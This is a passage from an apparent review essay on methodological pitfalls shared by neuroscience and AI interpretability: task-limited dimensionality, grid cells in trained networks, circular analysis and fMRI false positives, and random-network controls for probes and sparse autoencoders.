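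They tested the limit on two monkeys that reached in eight directions. For monkey H, T was 600 milliseconds, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians. Time contributes a factor of 3.80 and the angle a factor of 2.75. Multiplying them gives a limit of 10.5.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Limit set by the task | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

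The dimensionality hardly changed when Gao and colleagues discarded two-thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's. But when they analysed shorter stretches of the reach, the dimensionality fell roughly in proportion to the duration. The task therefore seemed to limit the dimensionality more than the number of neurons did.

Gao and colleagues also showed that activity with no structure except smoothness would reach the limit exactly, so a dimensionality near the limit isn't evidence of a simple circuit. They concluded that motor cortex activity occupied almost as many dimensions as it could. That seems slightly overstated, since the measured values are about two-thirds and one-half of the limits, so something else may also constrain the activity.

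The limit depends partly on the brain, because τ and Δ come from the recordings. Activity that changes more slowly has a lower limit in the same task. Ganguli acknowledges in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimensionality reflects both the task's complexity and how the brain encodes the task.

Comparing the three numbers suggests what is limiting the result:

| Measured dimensionality | Probable limit | What might raise it |
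|---|---|---|
| Near the number of neurons, far below the task's limit | The recording | More neurons |
| Near the task's limit, far below the number of neurons | The task and the smoothness of the activity | A more varied task |
| Far below both | The circuit | Possibly neither |

In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, and faster between trials than during a stimulus. The recording therefore seems to have limited the dimensionality they measured. For the last row of the table, Gao and colleagues give the theoretical example of a fast circuit whose connections amplify a few patterns and suppress the rest.

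### How many neurons are enough

Physiologists can record only a few neurons at once, and the theory is more encouraging about this limit. The number they can record has doubled about every 7.4 years. Gao and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, it would take 100 to 200 years to reach the millions or billions of neurons in the mammalian circuits of interest.

A small sample can be enough if each pattern of activity is spread over many neurons. Almost any group of neurons then shows roughly the same path. If one neuron carries a pattern alone, a recording that misses it loses the pattern. For activity that is spread out in this way, the number of neurons needed is about

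M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log C + c₂ log N + c₃)

Here K is the number of task parameters, ε is the acceptable error in the distances between activity patterns, C is the neural task complexity, N is the total number of neurons in the region, and the other symbols are constants. N appears only inside a logarithm, so going from a million neurons to a billion increases its term by only half. Halving the acceptable error requires recording four times as many neurons. For reaches in three dimensions, Gao and colleagues predicted a limit of about 25 dimensions and estimated that recording 300 neurons would keep the error within 20%.

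They checked the formula by treating each monkey's recorded neurons as the whole circuit and analysing random subsets. As predicted, the number of neurons needed grew with the logarithm of the reach's duration. But this test can't show how well 109 neurons represent the rest of the motor cortex. The theory assumes that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, which may be false if the unrecorded neurons belong to another region or cell type.

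### Ten thousand neurons and thousands of images

If recordings look low-dimensional because the tasks are simple, richer tasks should produce more dimensions. Perich reports that motor cortex activity does have more dimensions across a broad range of movements than during the usual point-to-point reaches.

Stringer and colleagues (2019) tested vision with a much richer set of stimuli, recording about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while showing the mice about 2,800 natural images twice each. Random noise differs between the two presentations, so comparing them helps isolate the activity the images caused. The variance of this activity declined slowly across components, with the nth having about 1/n as much as the first. If 10,000 components followed this rule exactly, the first ten would hold 30% of the variance and the first hundred 53%.

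Stringer and colleagues argued that the decline is almost as slow as it can be. A slower decline would spread the information over more dimensions, but tiny changes to an image could then completely change the response. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar decline in macaques, though with only 166 neurons.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that noise had biased the original estimate. With a new method, they estimated that the variance falls more slowly than 1/n over the first ten components, roughly as 1/n^0.5, and then faster, as 1/n^1.2. This weakens the claim that V1 sits exactly at the theoretical limit. It also changed two measures of dimensionality in opposite directions:

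| | 1/n decline | Pospisil and Pillow's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 75% of the variance | 902 | 357 |
| Participation ratio, relative to the 1/n decline | 1 | 1.68 |

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Population X has one component with a variance of 10 and 40 components with a variance of 0.25 each. Population Y has five with a variance of 3.5 each and ten with a variance of 0.25 each. Both have a total variance of 20. X needs 21 components to reach 75% of that total and Y needs five, yet Y has the higher participation ratio, at 6.5 compared with 3.9. The participation ratio depends mainly on how evenly the largest components share the variance, while the number of components needed to reach 75% also depends on the many small ones. Pospisil and Pillow point out the contradiction themselves. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of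 population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation "substantially lower-dimensional".

Researchers also disagree about whether the small components matter. In Pospisil and Pillow's analysis, the ten largest components had, on average, 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron, so another brain area could read them easily, but they held only about 30% of the variance. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that researchers must look beyond the leading dimensions to understand the visual code. A component's variance doesn't show how much it matters, because a small component may be essential for telling two similar images apart. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can lose a model's answer by leaving out a direction with little variance.

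### When the circuit sets the limit

A circuit can also restrict its own activity when there is no task. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed recordings of 125 to 520 neurons per session from the visual cortex of mice facing a blank grey screen. Extrapolating to larger populations, they estimated that the participation ratio levels off by the time the population reaches a few thousand neurons.

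They attribute this to many weak correlations, which they trace to strong recurrent connections. If all N neurons have the same variance, and the correlations between them average zero with a standard deviation of s, then

D = N / (1 + (N − 1)s²)

With s at 0.05, 275 neurons give 163 dimensions and 10,000 give 385, but the number of dimensions never exceeds 400, however many neurons are recorded. Dahmen and colleagues checked the extrapolation against recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex, and it agreed well with the measured values.

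In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues reported that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons. The two findings may be compatible. Dahmen and colleagues caution that not every measure of dimensionality has to level off, and the participation ratio gives small components little weight. Manley and colleagues also recorded across the cortex, where new regions may add patterns that a larger sample from one region would not.

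### Interpretations that depend on the dataset

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but the activations still depend on the inputs they choose. Fifty prompts can't reveal more than 50 dimensions, even in a layer with thousands of units.

A narrow set of inputs can also make two features look like one. Suppose activation a is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, while activation b is 1 for a film and −1 for a restaurant. A researcher who uses only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews will find that a and b are always equal. The participation ratio is 1, and the researcher may call the diagonal, along which a and b rise together, the "sentiment direction". But a positive restaurant review has activations of 1 and −1, so its projection onto that direction is 0, midway between positive and negative. With equal numbers of all four kinds of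 review, a and b vary independently and the participation ratio is 2.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. They tried to interpret units in its final layer by reading the sentences that activated each one most. For unit 221, the result depended on the source of the sentences:

| Source | Sentences that activated unit 221 most |
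|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events on a particular date |
| Novels | Characters taking out a document, a card or a walkie-talkie |

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four sources, without knowing how the researchers had selected each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. The patterns were therefore real, but each unit had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four sources. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as units did (82% of sets), so finding a pattern is not evidence that the model uses that direction.

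Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT's activations are arranged. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions of the space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, and so have something in common, but those from one source may be unrelated to those from another. Some patterns held more widely, such as a word's frequency rising or falling steadily along a unit's direction. This happened for 27.0% of the word-unit pairs tested in novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both.

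Researchers can reduce the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied units that predict a particular next word, using prompts from at least two parts of a large, mixed text collection. It argues that such units are less likely to change meaning between sources, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. The study looked only at inputs that strongly activated each unit, so the units may play other roles when less active.

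### Varying the task

Researchers can check whether the task is limiting the measured dimensionality by making the task more varied and measuring again. As long as the dimensionality keeps rising, the task is still limiting it. Once it stops rising, they can repeat the analysis with fewer neurons. If the dimensionality falls, the recording may have been too small. If it stays the same, the circuit is a more likely explanation for the low dimensionality.

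The same check works for a language model, with new kinds of text in place of new movements. In this made-up example, two networks look identical until the researcher adds more kinds:

| Kinds of text | Dimensions in network A | Dimensions in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 29 | 15 |
| 8 | 56 | 15 |

Network B's activity may really be limited to about 15 dimensions for text of these kinds, while network A's limit is still unknown.

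The measurement can also level off too early, because rare inputs add little variance. Suppose ten components each have a variance of 1, and one input in a thousand activates an eleventh, giving it a variance of 0.001. The participation ratio rises only from 10 to 10.002. A researcher would probably miss the eleventh component without testing those rare inputs separately.

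## Grid cells in trained networks and what a match with the brain shows

When a network trained on an animal's task develops the same pattern of activity as the animal's brain, the task may be the reason for the pattern. Attempts to explain grid cells this way led to a long dispute about when that inference is justified.

### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal reaches any of many evenly spaced points on the floor. The points form a lattice of equilateral triangles, usually called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* dates the discovery of grid cells to 2005. They are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which typically fires in only one or two places in a small enclosure.

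Grid cells form groups called modules. Within a module, the grids have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next. One module can't identify the animal's position, because its activity repeats, but several together can. Along a line, for example, the combined activity of modules with spacings of 30 and 40 centimetres repeats only every 120 centimetres.

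Path integration means tracking position from self-motion. An animal that walks 3 metres north and 4 metres east can work out that it is 5 metres from where it started, even in the dark. Many researchers believe that grid cells contribute to this ability. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues note in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) that there is little direct evidence for this, because experimenters struggle to separate grid cells from the rest of the entorhinal cortex.

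Modellers had already built networks that path-integrate with grid cells, using connections that excite nearby cells and inhibit more distant ones. These models correctly predicted that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across environments. But their designers chose the connections to produce grids, so the models could not show why a brain would use grids.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

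In 2018 two groups studied networks whose connections were set by training. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei gave recurrent networks a simulated animal's velocity and trained them to report its position. Some units developed lattice-shaped firing patterns and others developed bands, although the lattices were often square instead of hexagonal. Banino and colleagues trained a more complex network to predict the activity of simulated place cells, and reported hexagonal grids. They described the grids as emerging in a generic network trained to path-integrate. If grids appear in networks that weren't designed to produce them, they may be an optimal solution to navigation, which would explain why several species have them.

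To decide whether a unit is grid-like, researchers run the trained network along many paths and map the unit's average activity across the arena. They correlate this map with shifted copies of itself to produce a second map, then correlate the second map with rotated copies of itself. For a hexagonal grid, the second map looks the same after a rotation of 60° or 120°, but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. One common grid score is the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120° minus the highest of the correlations at the other three angles. If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.8 at 60° and 120°, and 0.1, −0.2 and 0 at the other angles, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A similar score based on 90° rotations detects square lattices.

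A unit can get a high grid score by chance, because smoothed random noise contains blobs that are sometimes arranged with hexagonal symmetry. If one noise map in 1,000 passed the threshold, a network of 4,096 units would contain about four false grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than smoothed noise. The network also failed when the simulated animal walked past the edge of its training arena, where most units' activity froze.

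The results also depend on the threshold. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) accepts units that score above 0.3 and suggests that the sensitivity of such criteria may explain part of the variation between its training runs.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the nonlinearity, the training procedure and the way the network had to report its position. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

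Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but Schaeffer and colleagues found possible grid cells in fewer than 10% of those that did. They concentrated their search around settings that had produced grids before, so a broader search would probably have found a lower percentage.

The results depended mainly on the training target, the output that the network had to produce. Networks trained to report Cartesian or polar coordinates did not develop grids, although Cueva and Wei had reported square grids with Cartesian coordinates. Networks trained to reproduce place cells with simple bell-shaped (Gaussian) responses did not develop grids either. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell had a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression. This shape is called a difference of Gaussians because it comes from subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one.

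Even using a difference of Gaussians was not enough to produce grids. Earlier papers had described one with Gaussians of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which scales the narrow and wide bumps so that each adds up to 1 across the population. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the equal-height version, they got no grids. They then tried 1,086 networks with other height ratios, chosen to be close to the softmax version. Only one matched that version's grid scores, and two networks with the same settings as that one but different random starting weights did not.

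The grids also lacked some properties of real ones. Almost every network had a single module, and the researchers' choice of place-cell width determined that module's grid spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells multiple fields and a range of widths, like those of real place cells, the networks still path-integrated well but developed no grids.

### How the target selects a spatial frequency

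Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had explained why the target matters so much. The hidden units must reproduce the place cells' activity through one layer of weights. They can do this most efficiently by learning the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in the targets, much as principal component analysis would. In a simplified account of training, one unit's map g changes as

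dg/dt = Σg − λg

Here Σ measures how similar the place-cell targets are at each pair of positions, and λ is a constant decay. The pattern that Σ amplifies most grows fastest and eventually dominates the map.

If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, these patterns are waves of activity across the floor. How much Σ amplifies a wave depends on its power in the shape of a single place cell. For a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a wide one of width σ₂, scaled as in the softmax version, the power is approximately

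(e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2))²

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For a simple bump, the second term is absent. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the formula gives:

| Pattern across the arena | Simple bump | Bump with surround |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform activity | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wavelength of 160 cm | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Wavelength of 80 cm | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Wavelength of 40 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 |

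With the simple bump, uniform activity dominates, and it has no lattice. Subtracting the surround cancels the uniform pattern and leaves a peak near 80 centimetres. If waves of 160 and 80 centimetres start equally strong and grow at the rates in the last column, the shorter one is nearly 3,000 times as strong after 50 units of time. Doubling both widths doubles the dominant wavelength, so the researchers' choice of width sets the grid's spacing. If the two Gaussians have equal height instead, the wide one is larger in total, so subtracting it no longer cancels the uniform pattern, which dominates again.

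A single wave gives stripes, and waves of the favoured length can run in any direction. The last step is to keep the units' activity from going negative, for example with a ReLU. To a first approximation, this favours sets of three waves whose directions, drawn as arrows of equal length, sum to zero. Such arrows must point 120° apart, and the three waves together form a hexagonal lattice.

This derivation doesn't use velocity. The surround determines the grid's spacing, and the limit on negative activity makes it hexagonal, whether or not the network path-integrates. A researcher can therefore choose a target that produces grids even though it contains no grid pattern itself.

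### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agreed with their theory, because grids appeared when it predicted them and were absent when it did not. On this view, even thousands of networks without grids are unsurprising, because they lacked the conditions that grids need.

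Sorscher and colleagues also consider the conditions biologically reasonable. Firing rates can't be negative, and they interpret the surround as grid cells exciting place cells for the current position while inhibiting those for nearby positions. In three different architectures, they found that broad place cells gave square lattices, adding a surround gave irregular patterns, and also preventing negative values gave hexagonal grids. A small penalty on large weights helped their networks track position outside the training arena, which Banino and colleagues' network could not do.

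In their rejoinder, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, said that their complaint was not about fine-tuning. They objected to presenting grids as a consequence of path integration when an unusual target produced them. They also argued that the theory's predictions often failed:

| Prediction or claim | Result in the rejoinder |
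|---|---|
| A suitable peak in the target's power leads to grids | Most networks with such targets had none |
| Preventing negative activity favours hexagonal over square lattices | The same networks developed both |
| Gaussian targets can give square lattices | The lattices disappeared with little or no dropout |
| Grids tolerate changes in place-cell width | True in the reply for 11 to 13 cm, but not in a sweep from 8 to 20 cm |

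Dropout means switching off randomly chosen units during training. Reducing it removed the lattices without harming path integration.

Sorscher and colleagues' own summary calls the surround essential, so both groups accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. They disagree about whether the surround is a plausible constraint or builds the expected result into the model. Recordings support the critics. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), also by Schaeffer's group, used data from real place cells to test the theory's two main assumptions about them, that individual cells have a suppressive surround and that the population covers space evenly. It found both likely to be false.

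### Later evidence

Later experiments showed that grids and path integration can each occur without the other. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) trained a different kind of network on the same problem. With Gaussian targets, the network path-integrated as well as before but had no hexagonal grids. Without velocity input, it could not path-integrate but still developed grids. This is a double dissociation, though between a skill and a pattern of activity rather than between two lesions.

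Even when a trained network develops grid cells and can path integrate, the grid cells may not be responsible for the path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a trained network. Path integration depended on a group of units with band-like maps, while the units with high grid scores were not crucial, so a researcher who looked only at the maps would have credited the wrong units.

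Other objectives produce grids more reliably. *Hexagons all the way down* describes networks trained to preserve distances, so that equal steps across the floor cause equal changes in the population's activity. In one such model, every unit was grid-like. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several grid modules without place-cell targets by training networks to path-integrate and to keep the activity for different positions well separated.

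Path integration may therefore be part of the explanation. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these theories, favours the view that grids come from optimising a code for position to be both efficient and able to path-integrate. It attributes the shared alignment of different units' grid axes to path integration. However, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* obtained grid-like units without explicit motion input, using sequences of sensory observations that changed smoothly along the animal's path. The networks could still have inferred movement from those sequences.

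### Can similarity scores identify the right network?

A grid score compares a network with the brain one unit at a time. Researchers also compare whole populations, often by using linear regression to predict the activity of recorded neurons from a network's activations. Networks trained with the surround target predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. This puzzled Schaeffer and colleagues, because such networks had few grid cells and only one module.

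They suspected that networks with more varied activity maps score higher. A regression can combine 100 different maps into many more shapes than it can make from five, whatever mechanism produced them. Among the architectures they tested, those with a higher participation ratio predicted the mouse data better. They cautioned that this correlation was only preliminary evidence, but other groups found a similar relationship for monkey vision and human hearing.

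Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the scores used to compare networks with brains by replacing the brain with networks whose designs they knew. They recorded 3,000 units at a time from a target network as it processed images, then asked which of six candidates matched it best. One candidate always had the target's architecture, usually with different starting weights. The others included convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. The recordings had no noise, so the test was much easier than any comparison with a brain.

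They scored candidates by the accuracy of linear regression and by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to representational similarity analysis and compares which images evoke similar activity in the two networks. Regression ranked the correct architecture first for most layers, but ranked a wrong one first for several layers of three targets. For example, it matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist would have concluded that ResNet18 contained feedback. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, although some wrong candidates scored nearly as high.

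Scientists can't expect their candidate models to include an exact copy of the brain, so Han and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, leaving each target's exact architecture out of the candidates, and checked whether the scores distinguished the two classes.

| Target | Layers | No significant difference with CKA | No significant difference with regression |
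|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

CKA failed to separate the classes in 15 of 54 layers, and regression failed in 10. Even where the average scores differed, individual networks from the two classes often overlapped, so a study comparing only one network from each class could easily favour the wrong class.

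This makes small differences between brain models hard to interpret. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys, scores for very different architectures had a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of four visual areas. AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Han and colleagues suggest designing images to which rival architectures should respond differently. For example, images that test for interactions between widely separated parts could distinguish a network with long-range connections from one with only local ones.

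### Familiar patterns in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers also find patterns familiar from neuroscience, such as the curve detectors Olah and colleagues described in image classifiers. Such a pattern could come from the task, the training data, the architecture or the required output. Finding it in several networks doesn't identify the cause if the networks share all of these. Researchers can change one of these factors at a time and retrain, as they did with grid cells, and can ablate the units to see whether the network performs worse without them. Retraining a large language model for every comparison would cost too much, so they may have to test such explanations on smaller models.

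Schaeffer and colleagues recommend describing the conditions in which a pattern does not emerge as well as those in which it does. This requires researchers to report their failed training runs. If each of 50 set-ups has a 5% chance of producing a convincing pattern by accident, the chance of at least one success is 92%. If one set-up succeeds and the researchers publish only that one, the pattern looks like a natural result of the task. If they also report the other 49, readers can see that one success is no more than chance would produce.

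## Circular analysis and false positives

In a circular analysis, researchers choose the units that show an effect and then use the same data to measure how large the effect is. This can make a chance result look like a discovery within a single experiment, much as publishing only the training runs that succeeded can.

### Strong correlations from pure noise

Suppose an experimenter records 10,000 units during 20 stimuli and looks for units whose activity follows the stimulus's brightness. In fact, every unit's activity is pure noise. With only 20 stimuli, an unrelated unit still has about a 1% chance of a correlation above 0.56 or below −0.56. About 100 units will therefore pass a cut-off of 0.56, and brightness will seem to explain almost 40% of the variance in their activity. Twenty new stimuli reveal the mistake:

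| | Original stimuli | New stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Selected units beyond the cut-off | about 100 | about 1 |
| Average correlation, counted in the direction first found | 0.62 | about 0 |

Selection also exaggerates real effects. If a unit's true correlation is 0.3, it passes the cut-off only when noise raises the estimate to at least 0.56, so the experimenter will report nearly twice the true value.

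The distortion can also affect comparisons that were not used in the selection. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to C or D. Choosing the region by the difference between A and D favoured places where noise had raised the response to A, so the region seemed to respond more to A than to B (p < 0.01). Choosing the region with independent data removed this false difference.

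Grouping neurons by their baseline activity can be circular too, as *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains. Suppose every neuron fires at an average of 10 spikes per second and a drug has no effect. Noise gives some neurons a baseline measurement of 8 and others 12. Both groups will average about 10 in the next measurement, so the drug will seem to excite the quiet neurons and inhibit the active ones.

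### Double dipping in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into many thousands of small blocks called voxels, so researchers have many to select from.

In 2009, Vul and colleagues questioned studies that had found strong correlations between people's brain activity and their personality or emotions. Some of these correlations were above 0.8, which seemed implausible because neither a questionnaire nor a scan gives the same result twice. If repeated questionnaires correlate at 0.8 and repeated scans at 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between the two measures is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if the underlying quantities are perfectly correlated. Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in 55 articles. More than half of the articles reported an average over only those voxels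 whose correlations passed a threshold.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that searching the whole brain with a properly corrected threshold is a valid test of whether a correlation exists. This supports the claim that the effects exist, but not their reported size. Few researchers disputed that selection inflates correlations. The debate was mainly about which studies it had affected and by how much.

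Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called the practice "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. Another 14% gave too little detail to tell. The main conclusion of a paper with a circular analysis can still be true, since the analysis may concern a minor point or exaggerate a real effect. The Psychologist reported that the warning also applied to recordings from single cells and scalp electrodes.

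Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a related problem, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. For example, nearby neurons are more likely to connect, and this alone produces clusters in a network. A researcher who compares a brain with a completely random network may announce the clusters as a new principle, but a null model that includes the effect of distance would have them too. Rubinov estimates that such reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade.

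### The dead salmon and the resting volunteers

Testing many voxels produces false positives even without circular analysis. Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. They found significant activity in 16 of 8,064 voxels before correcting for the number of tests, and in none afterward.

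The mistake was common. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that 100,000 tests at p < 0.001, once a usual threshold, would produce up to 100 false positives. An earlier survey cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 made no formal correction for multiple comparisons.

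Corrections can also fail. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the standard software on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses as if the volunteers had been performing tasks, so any task-related activity the software found was a false positive. At the usual setting, no more than 5% of the analyses should have produced a false positive. Tests of individual voxels met this standard. But researchers often test clusters instead. They keep the voxels above a threshold and check whether a group of neighbours is larger than chance would produce. For clusters, the false-positive rate reached 70% in the worst cases.

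The paper originally said that the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies." Nichols later explained that 40,000 was roughly the total number of fMRI studies, not the number of invalid ones (Discover, *Cluster Failure*). In *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016), he and his colleagues proposed the wording "a number of fMRI studies" and singled out weakly significant results as the main concern. The journal, PNAS, first declined the change, according to Discover (2016), but later published a correction.

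*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the cluster tests fail only when the threshold for including voxels is low, and that this was already well known. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, answered their critics with further tests, including simulated tasks with several types of event. The dispute is about how many published results the problem affects. It doesn't change the finding that common software, with settings researchers used, produced far too many false positives.

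Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same data by analysing it in different but reasonable ways. In a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams analysed the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how each team tested nine hypotheses about whether a particular brain region was active. No two teams used the same analysis, and on average about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on a given hypothesis. If a single team had tried many of these analyses and published only its favourite, readers could not have known that the result depended on that choice.

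### Remedies

The simplest remedy for circular analysis is to select units with one part of the data and measure them with another. This removes the bias but leaves less data for each step.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among the 10,000 noise units at 5%, each unit must reach p < 0.000005, which raises the cut-off for the correlation from 0.56 to about 0.83. The experimenter would then usually miss a unit with a true correlation of 0.6. A less strict method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results instead.

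Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want, but it doesn't show that the planned analysis is a good one. All 70 teams could have preregistered their methods and still disagreed. Running an analysis on null data, like the resting scans, tests whether it finds effects that aren't there.

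### Dead salmons in artificial networks

An artificial network with random weights can provide null data for interpretability. It has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it learned must be false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised BERT. Some patterns of activity correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe could also predict the review's sentiment to some extent.

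Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but not the probe's success, which isn't due to chance. A random network's activations still contain information about words such as "terrible", and the probe can learn from this by itself.

Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained network, then

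p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

They applied the test to three probes, using 100 random networks each time:

| What the probe predicted | Trained model | Better than guessing | Significantly better than random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All layers | No layers |
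| Each word's part of speech | BERT | All layers | Middle layers only |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m | All layers | Final layers |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the negative result for film reviews, because the probe used only the average activation over each text and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. For the place names, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word on input), so the comparison isolates what the trained layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%.

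### Features of random networks

Sparse autoencoders also find features in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. To score each feature, they had a language model read the passages that activated it most, write a description, and use the description to judge where else the feature was active. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random embedding.

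One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂) = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

The directions change, but the same few f values remain active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Random networks may also make activations sparser, and Heap and colleagues left open which explanation matters more.

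The random networks' features lack abstraction. Most respond to only one word or a few, and they don't become more complex in later layers. In the trained model, some features respond to many different words and still fit their descriptions. The gap in scores was also clearer in smaller models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing.

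Another method did separate trained from random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in a model's activations, without an autoencoder. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold for a usable feature, and in Mistral 7B only 11 did. The gap between trained and random models is large, but the control used one random seed, and with only one random network, the p-value in Méloux and colleagues' test can't be below 0.5.

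In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values or kept them close to those values. In another they fixed the weights that determine when each dictionary item is active.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
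| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

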